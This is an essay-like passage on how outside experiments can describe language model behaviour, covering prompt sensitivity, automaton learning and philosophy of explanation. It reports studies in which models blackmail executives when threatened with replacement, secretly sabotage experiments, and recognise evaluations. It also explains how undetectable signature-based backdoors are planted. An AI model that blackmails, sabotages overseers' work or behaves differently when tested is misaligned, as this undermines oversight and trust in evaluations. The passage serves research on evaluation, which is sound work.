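According to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, giving the model a goal and adding a goal conflict each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, enough to raise a rate of 2% to 3%, or 50% to 60%. The other two large effects came from telling the model not to do things that people would disapprove of, and from telling it either to act independently or to consult people. The threat to the AI was not among the four largest effects, despite the attention given to blackmail under threat of replacement. Strategic and non-strategic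 factors contributed about equally overall, though the researchers acknowledge that a different choice of factors would have changed the split.

The equation has no interaction terms, which limits its use as a guide to manipulation. If someone fitted an equation of the same form to the refund assistant, using every combination of receipt and threat equally often, a legal threat would appear to multiply the odds of a refund by about 19. In fact, the threat multiplies them by 81 when there is no receipt and leaves them unchanged when there is one. An average effect in the AISI study may hide similar differences between situations.

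The study doesn't show why goal conflict matters. A model may pursue its goal against its users, or the mention of a conflict may draw its attention to the opportunity for misbehaviour. UK AISI points out that these explanations lead to different predictions about new situations. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), based on experience building more than 20 test scenarios, recommends that researchers rule out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion before they conclude that a model had a bad motive.

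### From one model to the next

The instructions in the AISI study had relatively large effects on models at every level of ability. Goal conflict had a larger effect on more capable models, but the effect varied a lot between individual models. Someone moving to a new model could therefore reasonably start with the same list of factors, but would have to measure their effects again.

Other studies found much larger differences. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* applied Anthropic's scenario to seven smaller models. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 3%, and three models never did. Adding a few permissive lines to the standing instructions raised Ministral 8B's rate from 18% to 68% but left some other models at zero, so those lines were not an intervention point for them.

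Even on one model, a phrase's effect can reverse when the surrounding prompt changes. A small personal study, *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with phrases that encourage long-term thinking and initiative. The phrases had opposite effects in two different prompts, and averaging the results would hide this.

Anthropic's researchers later tested newer models, using new scenarios instead of repeating the original comparison. In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a model objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and the ten other models never did in a combined 200. Several of those ten intervened without permission but told the team. The researchers developed the scenario mainly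 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would affect it.

Lynch and colleagues also note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests since 2025. An intervention point can stop working when a developer trains the behaviour away. A model may also behave better because it recognises a well-known test, and researchers can't tell from a low score on the old scenario whether training or recognition caused the improvement.

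### Wording and formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's accuracy can depend heavily on formatting details that should not matter. They kept the content of a task fixed and varied its layout, including the spacing, capital letters and separators. For one model, LLaMA-2-13B, changing the layout could change accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to layout. How well a layout worked on one model only weakly predicted how well it would work on another.

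Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested a different formatting feature, the chat template. Chat programs automatically add this set of markers to mark where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. Maczan asked eight small open-weight models about themselves with and without the template. With it, 53% of replies contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was only an AI and had no feelings. Without it, 36% did, and the share of replies claiming feelings or experiences rose from 1% to 15%.

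The template raised the rate of disclaimers in all eight models, which makes it an unusually reliable intervention point. The size of the effect varied more, with increases of 12, 19 and 23 percentage points in the three models that Maczan studied most closely. The largest of the eight models had only 9 billion weights, so these figures may not hold for current commercial systems. Still, the result counts against treating a model's description of itself as a fixed fact about the model.

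Rewording a prompt can matter as much as reformatting it. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studied what models do in public-service scenarios when nobody gives them a specific task. The researchers rewrote the opening prompt twice without changing its meaning and ran each version ten times. In an education scenario, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording, and in all with the other. In a separate pilot, a rewording reduced one model's attempts to probe the boundaries of its environment from about three turns per run to between 0 and 0.1.

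However, each model kept the same general kind of outcome under every rewording. The description "Qwen seldom produces anything unless someone gives it a task" stayed fairly accurate, since its rate of producing something was 30% or lower in 15 of 16 cases. A description that gave one exact rate would have been wrong once someone rephrased the prompt. This is a good reason to report results over several wordings, as with polite refund requests, even when the experimenter isn't studying wording.

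Sensitivity to wording is only useful for control if one can predict the direction of the change. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, propose measuring the two separately. They ask a model whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. They then keep the sentences the same and change the prompt to emphasise one of these relations. One measure counts how many answers change at all. Another is

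p(answer c with the prompt that emphasises c) − p(answer c with a neutral prompt).

The second measure is the average effect in the direction the experimenter intended. A prompt that changes many answers but scores near zero on this measure has made the model less predictable without giving her any control over it.

### Changing the reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought gives the experimenter another place to intervene. If she can edit it, she can stop the model after any sentence, change that sentence, and let the model continue from there. She still works only with text, but the model produced that text while working towards an answer. Users of many commercial models can't do this because the supplier hides the reasoning or doesn't let them edit it.

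Bogdan, Macar and colleagues used this method on maths problems in *Thought Anchors* (2025). To find out how much a sentence mattered, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it. They compared the final answers with those from runs in which the model had written a sentence with a different meaning at the same point. The sentences with the largest effects were typically those in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Only this finding about kinds of sentence could help with a new problem, because an individual sentence may never occur again.

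In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to the blackmail scenario, where models sometimes write about their own survival before they threaten the executive. When the researchers had the model write something else at those points, the rate of blackmail changed little. This counts against a survival motive more directly than DeepMind's shutdown experiment does, because the researchers left the prompt unchanged and replaced only the sentences that seemed to reveal the motive. Such a motive could still influence the model without appearing in its reasoning.

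The researchers also found that replacement sentences they wrote themselves had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks. The effects were larger when they let the model generate many continuations and selected one with the content they wanted, probably because a sentence in the model's own style fits better with what comes before. Deleting a sentence is often not enough to remove an idea, since the model may write the same thing again later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer came back. Important plans were hard to remove in this way, but removing them had large effects.

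Finally, they looked at hints that change a model's answer but are never mentioned in its reasoning. Such a hint's influence built up gradually over many sentences, and it persisted when they removed the hint from the prompt but kept the reasoning written so far. To undo the effect, an experimenter therefore has to discard the reasoning as well and start again.

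## How complete a description can outside experiments give?

The shutdown and blackmail experiments identified features that change what a model does, and some measured the size of the effect. But people who rely on a model also want to know what it will do in untested cases. A functional description therefore includes a response function, which gives the output for every combination of intervention points, and a scope, which is the set of conditions under which the function holds. For the refund assistant, the response function is 0.1 + 0.8 × max(R, L). Its scope might be first messages in English, sent to the current version of the model under the shop's current instructions.

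### Predicting combinations that nobody has tried

A function can fit every result so far and still be wrong. Suppose the experimenter has tested the bare request and three versions that each add one feature. The true function fits her four results, but so does an equation like UK AISI's, which adds up contributions to the log-odds. For a request with both a receipt and a legal threat, the true function gives a 90% chance of a refund, while the log-odds equation gives 99.9%. If she sends that request 100 times, she should see about ten refusals, whereas the log-odds equation predicts almost none.

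She learns more when the new cases differ more from the old ones. If she has tested only requests about faulty goods, she might predict the results for late deliveries, and narrow the scope if the predictions fail. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes tests of this sort. The researchers inferred a language model's beliefs from its answers to questions framed in three ways, including requests for probabilities and for decisions. They fitted their equations to two framings and predicted the answers to the third, then did the same with three subject areas. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

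A model's description of its own behaviour needs the same test. In nine evaluations, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more favourable but no more specific to the model being asked.

### How researchers score descriptions

Real systems have no known right answer to check a description against, so researchers have built artificial systems with known rules and tested how well a language model can work out those rules from outside. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) created an early benchmark for this, *FIND*, with more than 2,000 functions. One of them returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". The language model can run the function on any inputs and must then describe it in words,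 code or both.

FIND scores a description written as code by running it alongside the true function. For numerical functions, the code succeeds if its mean squared error is less than 10% of the function's own mean square. For functions on strings of letters, the outputs have to match exactly. To score a description in words, a second language model reads it and picks which of three input-output pairs came from the function. When GPT-4 chose its own inputs, its descriptions in words succeeded on 82% of the string functions, but its code succeeded on only 23%. A description can be good enough to pick one pair out of three but too vague to predict an output. Overall, the best system failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

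Scoring by average error has a different weakness, which is that a description can pass while being badly wrong over a small range. In one example, the true function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, yet placed the drop between −6 and 0. Its own results included an output of 8.05 at x = 5, where its description gives 0.7. Because the description is right almost everywhere else, its error over FIND's whole test range, from −128 to 128, is about 4%, well within the limit. Someone who used it at x = 3 would still get 0.7 instead of about 9.7. Schwettmann and colleagues also found that language models could miss small regions where a function broke its usual rule.

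Some of GPT-4's failures came from searching too narrowly. It tended to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds only to, say, spiders. When the researchers gave it ten starting words, two of them relevant, its success rate on functions of this type rose from 56% to 89%.

Later benchmarks changed the scoring. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORACLE, a benchmark of 96 hidden systems, including circuits, ciphers and game strategies. The language model gets a fixed number of queries, such as 10 or 20, and in most tasks must then predict the outputs for inputs it hasn't tried. It never has to describe the system. The best of 19 models, OpenAI's o3, averaged over 70% on most of the easy systems and about 40% on most of the hard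 ones. The models were commonly weak at planning which inputs to try next.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) compares passive observation with choosing one's own queries. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten random examples, while a statistical method kept improving with up to 100. GPT-4o did better when it could choose what to try. A fresh copy given the same queries and results did worse, so part of the benefit came from testing one's own guesses. Inventing needlessly complicated rules caused 17 of 20 failures on small programs, and neglecting the data caused 16 of 20 failures on equations.

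Geng and colleagues mostly used a language model to grade how closely the wording of each answer matched the true description. Such comparisons can mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that an automated system's apparent agreement with human-written explanations hid deeper problems. For someone who wants to manipulate a system, a better test is how well a description predicts the system's behaviour, provided the test cases include the unusual conditions she cares about. The models in FIND, ORACLE and Geng's study all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

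### A machine that questions can identify exactly

For some simple systems, questions from outside can produce a description that is complete and correct. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and either accepts or rejects the sequence it has read so far. It is one of Ashby's machines with input, with a yes-or-no output. The computer scientist Dana Angluin published a method for learning such machines, called L*, in 1987. As Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) explain in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, it relies on a teacher who can answer two kinds of question:

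- A membership query asks whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. This is an ordinary query.
- An equivalence query proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is a sequence that the two machines treat differently.

Suppose the shop also has a program that alerts a manager whenever a customer's last two messages were both complaints. Each message is either a complaint (C) or neutral (N), and the program accepts a conversation if it ends with an alert. L* first tests the empty conversation, then C, then N. None causes an alert, so it proposes a single-state machine that never alerts. The teacher rejects this and gives CC as a counterexample.

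The counterexample shows that the empty conversation and C must lead to different states, even though neither causes an alert. One more complaint causes an alert after C but not after the empty conversation. L* therefore adds "one more complaint" as a second test, applies it to every conversation on its list, and extends the list until no new pattern of answers appears:

| Conversation so far | Alert now? | Alert after one more complaint? | State |
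|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No | No | 1 |
| N | No | No | 1 |
| C | No | Yes | 2 |
| CN | No | No | 1 |
| CC | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| CCN | No | No | 1 |
| CCC | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Conversations with the same answers belong to the same state. The table also shows how the machine moves between states. From state 2, for example, a complaint leads to state 3 and a neutral message leads back to state 1. L* proposes this three-state machine, and the teacher accepts it. The process takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states. L* never looks inside the program, and its states are groups of histories after which the program responds in the same way to everything that follows.

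Equivalence queries are the hard part in practice, because an experimenter has no teacher to tell her that her description is wrong. Weiss and colleagues faced this problem with recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of internal numbers after each. They could easily answer membership queries by running the network on the sequence in question. For equivalence queries, they grouped the network's internal numbers into a rough automaton and compared it with the one L* proposed. Wherever the two disagreed, they ran the network to see which was right. In 36 of 54 experiments with networks trained to imitate small random automata, this method recovered the exact automaton.

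They also tried to answer equivalence queries from outside, by testing random sequences. One network had learned to recognise balanced brackets and made no errors on its roughly 44,600 training sequences. In 400 seconds, random testing produced an automaton that handled brackets nested two deep, while the method that used the network's internal numbers reached a depth of eight. The internal method also found a sequence with unbalanced brackets that the network wrongly accepted. A second network recognised simple email addresses perfectly in training and testing. The internal method soon showed that this network also accepted "25.net", but random testing found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied.

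Even the internal method doesn't guarantee that the final automaton matches the network. In one experiment it returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. For the email network, it ran out of time after producing a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance.

L* also requires consistent answers, but a language model's replies vary. The experimenter can handle this by repeating each question. If the chance of a refund is always either 0.1 or 0.9, the majority of 11 replies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. The number of states is a bigger obstacle. Almost any change to the conversation so far can change a language model's response, so a small automaton could at best describe some narrow part of its behaviour, such as when it passes a case to a manager.

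### What a finite experiment leaves open

Without a teacher, the experimenter has to decide herself when to stop. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied what she can then conclude. He compared the outside experimenter to a psychiatrist, who learns about a patient through questions and answers, rather than to a brain surgeon. His machines have a finite number of states, and their output depends on the current state.

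His Theorem 2 says that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment could tell the two apart. Adding a counter produces such a machine. For example, the experimenter might have tested the alert program on conversations of up to 1,000 messages. The other machine has a copy of the program's three states for each number of messages from 0 to 1,000, and each message moves it to the next copy. Message 1,001 moves it to one last state, which it never leaves and in which it sends no alerts. This machine has 3,004 states, and it behaves the same as the simple program in every conversation she tried.

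Her results don't support the program with three states over the alternative. Most people would guess that program, and they would usually be right, but their guess is based on a view about how people write programs.

Even unlimited outside experiments can't fully determine a system's internal structure. Two systems are indistinguishable if they give the same outputs in every possible outside experiment. Suppose another version of the alert program counts consecutive complaints up to ten and sends an alert whenever the count is two or more. This version has 11 states but is indistinguishable from the three-state version.

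Moore's Theorem 4 shows that the behaviour still has a single simplest description. Among all machines indistinguishable from a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, ignoring how the states are labelled. L* always proposes the smallest machine that fits its table, so it finds this one for the alert program. This description may not explain the behaviour, however, because it can't show whether the real program keeps a longer count.

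The theorem requires the machine to be strongly connected, meaning that some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. Otherwise, an experimenter with only one copy might push it into a state it can never leave, and never see the rest of its behaviour. With a language model, she can usually leave such a state by opening a new conversation.

### A limit on size, and a combination lock

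The counter machine was possible only because the number of states had no limit. If the experimenter knows that the alert program has at most ten states, she can rule out the counter machine. More generally, Moore's Theorem 9 shows that a finite experiment can identify a strongly connected machine with no redundant states if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states and the possible inputs and outputs.

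The experiment may be very long, as Moore showed with a combination lock. Each correct symbol moves the lock one step towards opening, any wrong symbol returns it to the start, and the output stays the same until it opens. A lock with m symbols and n states has mⁿ⁻¹ combinations, so each extra state multiplies the number of combinations by m.

Suppose the refund assistant also grants a refund whenever the request contains a secret code of 12 letters and digits. There are 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possible codes. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 150 million years, even if a single reply were enough to test each one. Every experiment described so far would give the same results with or without this rule, and predictions about receipts, threats and polite wording would still succeed, however many were tested.

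Yet a machine that checks the code needs only 13 states. If a teacher supplied the counterexamples, L* could learn it with roughly 6,000 membership queries (13 states × 36 possible next characters × up to 13 follow-up tests). Nearly all the queries needed to learn the lock from outside are spent finding a first sequence that opens it. A limit on size therefore guarantees that a complete description is possible, but obtaining one is practical only when the limit is very small.

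### Triggers that give no clues

The search for the code is hopeless because a guess with 11 correct characters gets the same response as one with none. If each correct character noticeably raised the chance of a refund, the experimenter could find the characters one at a time by testing at most 12 × 36 = 432 options.

More generally, she can rely on a limited number of tests if the system is smooth, meaning that small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output. Suppose the chance of a refund never changes by more than one percentage point for each extra pound claimed. If she tests claims at intervals of £10, any claim in between is within £5 of one she has tested, so she knows its chance of success to within five percentage points. The layout experiments by Sclar and colleagues showed that she can't assume a language model responds this smoothly to text.

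Someone who deliberately plants a trigger can also hide all clues to it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company hides a backdoor in the program, which lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering the application. The company could then charge rejected applicants to tell them how to change the last few digits of the loan amount.

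The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Roughly speaking, the altered program checks whether an application carries a valid signature, hidden in details such as those digits. If it does, the program gives the decision the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like an honest program. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application on which the two programs differ, so the bank would fail even if it had both to compare. This trigger is also safer for its owner than the refund code. Anyone who overhears the code can use it, but seeing a signed application doesn't help anyone sign another.

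For two particular ways of training simple networks, they also proved that even someone who has the complete network and its training data can't tell whether it contains a backdoor, because the dishonest trainer alters only the random numbers used in training. It is not known whether this is possible with other popular training methods, but the result means that access to a network's internals is not a complete remedy either.

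One defence is to make the system smoother by adding random noise to each input, which disrupts the precise pattern that a backdoor needs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method of this kind, in which the defender must know the largest change that a backdoored input might contain. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Adding enough noise to stop every trigger might make the program useless for honest applications. The shop could try something similar by having another program reword every request before it reaches the assistant. That would probably destroy a 12-character code, but it might also change the order numbers.

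### Testing on the right inputs

The refund code does no damage if nobody sends it. If the experimenter tests a random sample of the requests that the shop will really receive, any trigger that she is likely to miss must also be rare among customers. To have a probability of at least 1 − η of meeting a trigger that appears in a fraction ε of the inputs, she needs about

m = ln(1/η) / ε

queries, a formula that Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives. For a 95% chance of meeting a trigger that appears in one request in 1,000, that comes to about 3,000 queries. Conversely, if she checks 3,000 random requests and finds no trigger, she can be 95% confident that triggers affect fewer than one in 1,000. This guarantee needs no assumption about the number of states in the system or about smoothness, only that she would notice a triggered reply and that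 her sample represents the system's real use.

Much depends on that last condition. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that has hardly ever met snow in testing and is then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. Suppose that a trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in a fifth of real inputs, and that it always causes harm. After 1,000 tests, the experimenter has less than a 10% chance of having seen it at all. In general, with m random tests, no method of estimating the rate of harm can guarantee an expected error below

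(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where δ is the trigger's share of real inputs and L is the difference it makes to the rate of harm. In this example, δ is 0.2 and L is 1, so the limit is 4.5 percentage points.

A tester who can choose her inputs will do much better with snow, because she can guess that it might matter and look for some. Srivastava's result for such testers concerns triggers scattered without any pattern, where guessing doesn't help. But ordinary users will on average meet these triggers as rarely as testers do. The triggers become common in use only if someone who knows where they are seeks them out, as the owner of the refund code would. Random testing therefore protects the shop fairly well against triggers that users meet by accident, but not against someone who already knows them.

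### Models that recognise tests

A representative sample is also not enough if the model can detect that it is being tested. Whether a query is a test is then a feature of the input that may change the output, as a receipt or a threat does. The experimenter can't easily vary this feature, because all her own queries are tests. If the refund assistant follows the shop's policy more strictly whenever it detects a test, she won't discover this by comparing her queries with each other.

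In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They showed the models records of 413 test interactions and 333 real ones, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

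The real conversations in the sample came from several models, and the style of the replies affected the judgements. Every model that judged them rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in judgements of real conversations, so what looks like recognition of tests may partly be recognition of style. A set of questions that worked well on one model could work poorly on another, so the researchers selected questions for each model separately.

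Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise a test when asked, but a model with that ability may never consider the question unprompted. Some evidence suggests that models do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later on. They also cite several studies in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the activations associated with recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested. The direction of the effect isn't obvious in advance. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

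The experimenter can partly treat recognition like any other feature. She can add or remove signs of a test, such as an implausibly tidy customer or a made-up company name, and see whether the results change. She can also start from a real conversation, as researchers at OpenAI proposed, by removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even when they replaced several messages.

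She can check her description's predictions against the shop's log, which records real use. The log contains 200 requests, 110 of them with receipts and none with a legal threat, so the description predicts 108 refunds, give or take about eight. If the log shows only 80, either the assistant treats real customers differently from the experimenter, or real requests contain something that her list of features leaves out.

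## Does such a description explain the behaviour or only restate it?

Suppose the experimenter's predictions match the shop's log, and she is confident that the chance of a refund is 0.1 + 0.8 × max(R, L). She can then advise a customer what to put in a request. Philosophers disagree about whether she has also explained the assistant's behaviour or only summarised it. This matters in practice because a summary of past results may be little help once conditions change.

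### Models that predict without explaining

The refund equation is what the philosopher Carl Craver calls a phenomenal model. Such a model gives a system's inputs and outputs but nothing about the mechanism between them. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), argues that a model like this can predict very well and still explain nothing. One of his examples is Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off:

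λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4).

With n = 3, Balmer's formula gives 6,562 ångströms, the wavelength of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum, but it doesn't explain why there is a line there.

Craver's main example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The equations predict the pulse's shape, size and speed, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they were only an "empirical description". The equation for the flow of sodium contains the term m³h. Hodgkin and Huxley used two variables, m and h, instead of one because that made the curves easier to fit. The term can be read as the chance that three particles in the cell's membrane have moved to open a path and that a fourth is not blocking it. They thought that quite different equations would have predicted the pulse equally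 well, so the success of theirs was no evidence for the particles. In Craver's view, the explanation came later, when biologists found the proteins that open and close to let sodium and potassium through.

The refund equation has the same weakness. The experimenter can write it as 0.1 + 0.8 × max(R, L) or as 0.1 + 0.8R + 0.8L − 0.8RL, and the two forms agree for every combination of receipt and threat. In the first form, the assistant seems to go by whichever piece of evidence is stronger. In the second, it seems to add the two together and correct for double counting. Her eight-row table gives her no reason to prefer either explanation.

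Craver and David Kaplan later turned this into a requirement they call model-to-mechanism mapping. Under this requirement, a model explains how a system works only if it corresponds at least partly to the mechanism inside it, though it need not include every detail. Words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" don't meet the requirement by themselves, because people often use them to gloss over a step that nobody understands.

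Craver defends this standard by arguing that an explanation gives people more control, because it shows why a relationship holds and therefore when it might fail. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. Povinelli added a trap to the bottom of the tube, and three of seven chimpanzees learned to avoid it by inserting the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. When he turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, the three kept using the far end. They seem to have learned a rule about the stick without understanding the trap.

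This example supports a weaker conclusion than Craver's. Someone who knew nothing about gravity could still discover, by trying the tube both ways up, that the trap matters only when it is at the bottom. Knowing the mechanism would give her a reason to turn the tube over. Similarly, when the supplier updates the model, the refund experimenter can't tell from her equation whether the effects of receipts and threats are likely to still hold.

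### The objection from the gas law

Woodward and another philosopher, Michael Rescorla, think that the mechanists' standard rules out perfectly good explanations. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, set out the objection in three steps:

1. Mechanists hold that a model explains something only if it describes the mechanism responsible.
2. They also hold that a law such as the ideal gas law describes a regularity and not the mechanism behind it.
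3. Mechanists must therefore deny that anyone can explain a balloon's expansion by citing the gas law and the fact that someone heated the gas.

Scientists give explanations of this kind all the time, so the conclusion would count heavily against the mechanists.

The ideal gas law is pV = nRT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its absolute temperature and R a constant. Suppose a balloon will burst if its volume grows by 10%. Anna heats it with a hair dryer from 20°C to 60°C, and the pressure stays about the same. The volume grows by about 14% (333 K/293 K), and the balloon pops. If she had stopped at 40°C, it would have grown by only 7% and survived. For Woodward, an explanation answers questions of this kind, about what would have happened if things had been different.

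One can find the answers without knowing anything about the inside of the system. Woodward's *Mechanistic Explanation* (2013) points out that one can establish that headache relief depends on taking aspirin while knowing little else about the relationship. His *Explanation in Neurobiology* (2014) applies the same approach to the brain. The published version discusses network models of how people retrieve a whole memory from part of it. These models leave out most neural detail, but he holds that they explain if they accurately capture how things depend on each other in the brain.

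Rescorla's main example is the Bayesian model of perception, in which the visual system combines the light reaching the eye with prior assumptions about the world, such as the assumption that light usually comes from above. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common, and a viewer's visual system gives light from above a probability of 0.9, then the probability of a bump is also 0.9, and she sees a bump. If that probability were lowered to 0.4, she should see a dent. Adams, Graf and Ernst showed in 2004 that experience can change people's assumption about lighting, so experimenters can manipulate it. Rescorla argues that the model explains perception because it correctly predicts how perception depends on such changes, even though it describes no neurons.

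### Why the balloon popped and why gases expand

Siegel and Craver reply that the objection confuses two kinds of explanation. An etiological explanation accounts for an event by its earlier causes, while a constitutive explanation accounts for a system's regular behaviour by its parts and their organisation. Anna's balloon popped because she heated it, and the gas law belongs in that etiological explanation. But the gas law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only states more precisely that they do. Using it to answer that question would be like saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. A constitutive explanation would describe molecules that move faster as the gas warms and hit the balloon's skin harder.

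They therefore reject the first step of the argument. They say that mechanists such as Craver and Kaplan accept any model that describes either an earlier cause of the thing to be explained or a relevant part of its mechanism. These mechanists also use Woodward's own test for causes. The same division applies to perception. Someone's assumption about lighting can explain why she saw a bump, but the Bayesian model doesn't explain why her visual system follows Bayes' rule at all. Neuroscientists have suggested that such assumptions lie in how cells in the sensory cortex are tuned. Siegel and Craver call this a step towards a constitutive explanation, though they leave open whether "tuning" is more than a placeholder for a later explanation.

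It is less clear whether Woodward and Rescorla misread the mechanists. In a footnote to his 2006 article, Craver does limit the discussion to constitutive explanation. But he also writes there, without that limit, that models explain when they describe mechanisms, and a reader could easily take this to cover all explanation. An earlier mechanist, Wesley Salmon, did deny that the gas law explains events. He thought an unbroken chain of physical interactions had to link causes to their effects, and the gas law leaves out the molecules that make up the chain. Siegel and Craver suspect that Woodward is still responding to Salmon.

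Their distinction holds whoever is right about that history. It also separates the gas law from generalisations that explain nothing. Low tide reliably comes before high tide but doesn't cause it, so that generalisation explains neither the event nor the regularity. In the shop's log, "polite customers get more refunds" is another such generalisation.

### Two questions about a refund

A customer sends a request with a receipt and no legal threat, and the assistant grants the refund. If he asks why, the experimenter can answer that it was because of the receipt, which raised his chance of a refund from 0.1 to 0.9. She can give this etiological explanation without looking inside the model. She should add that it is only probably true of his case, since some requests succeed without a receipt.

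He then asks why receipts lead to refunds. Her equation doesn't answer this, because it is what he wants explained. Saying that the assistant has a tendency to reward proof of purchase doesn't help either, because, like a dormitive virtue, it only renames the behaviour. A constitutive answer would trace how the model computes a high probability for words that grant the refund when the text it is given contains a receipt.

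His second question has another good answer, however. Siegel and Craver point out that regularities can also have etiological explanations, which describe how they came about. Biologists can describe how the kidney's parts work to explain why it keeps the concentration of the blood steady, but they can also describe how it evolved. The refund assistant has a history too. Perhaps the shop's standing instructions contain the line "Refund anyone who has a receipt". The shop can delete the line and send the same requests again. If receipts then stop working, the line explains why they worked before, and nobody has had to look inside the model. A developer could also train two copies of a model on different examples and compare how they respond to receipts, to test whether training explains the behaviour.

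Outside experiments can therefore explain single events and also any regularity that depends on something the experimenter can change from outside. They can't show how a receipt leads to a refund inside a model whose instructions and weights are already fixed.

### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a kind of explanation that seems to fall between an input-output table and a mechanism. A functional decomposition explains a system's capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities of the same system, organised in a certain order, without saying which parts carry them out. (Cummins called this functional analysis, but behaviour analysts use that name for their experiments.) For example, a child's ability to do long division might consist of the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and subtract.

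A table of divisions and answers would show only which ones the child gets right. The decomposition also predicts how she will do on other tasks. If she believes that 7 × 8 is 54, she should make mistakes in the divisions that use this product and not in the rest. Cummins required this kind of independent evidence for every simpler capacity. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011), uses that requirement to argue that a decomposition can be right or wrong about a system, and that researchers can find out which.

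The two forms of the refund equation suggest two decompositions. In one, the assistant rates the receipt and the threat and goes by the higher rating. In the other, it checks each separately and grants the refund if either check succeeds. Both produce the same eight rows, but their predictions differ when the evidence is weaker. Suppose a blurred receipt alone gets a refund half the time, and so does a vague threat alone. If the assistant goes by the higher rating, a request with both should still get a refund 50% of the time. With separate checks, each succeeds half the time, so at least one succeeds in 75% of cases, and the chance of a refund is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7. A hundred replies would usually be enough to tell 50% from 70%.

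Without the decomposition, a sceptic would have had no particular reason to try this case, though she could still say that it only adds a row to the table. The decomposition also has consequences outside refunds. If the assistant relies on a check for receipts, the experimenter can ask it directly whether various messages contain one. If it overlooks many handwritten receipts, refunds should fail for mostly the same ones.

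Claims about a model's motives need the same kind of evidence. Saying that a model resists shutdown because it has a drive to survive only restates the resistance, unless the drive also has other effects on its behaviour. Palisade and Google DeepMind looked for such an effect by raising the stakes of the shutdown.

### Sketches of mechanisms

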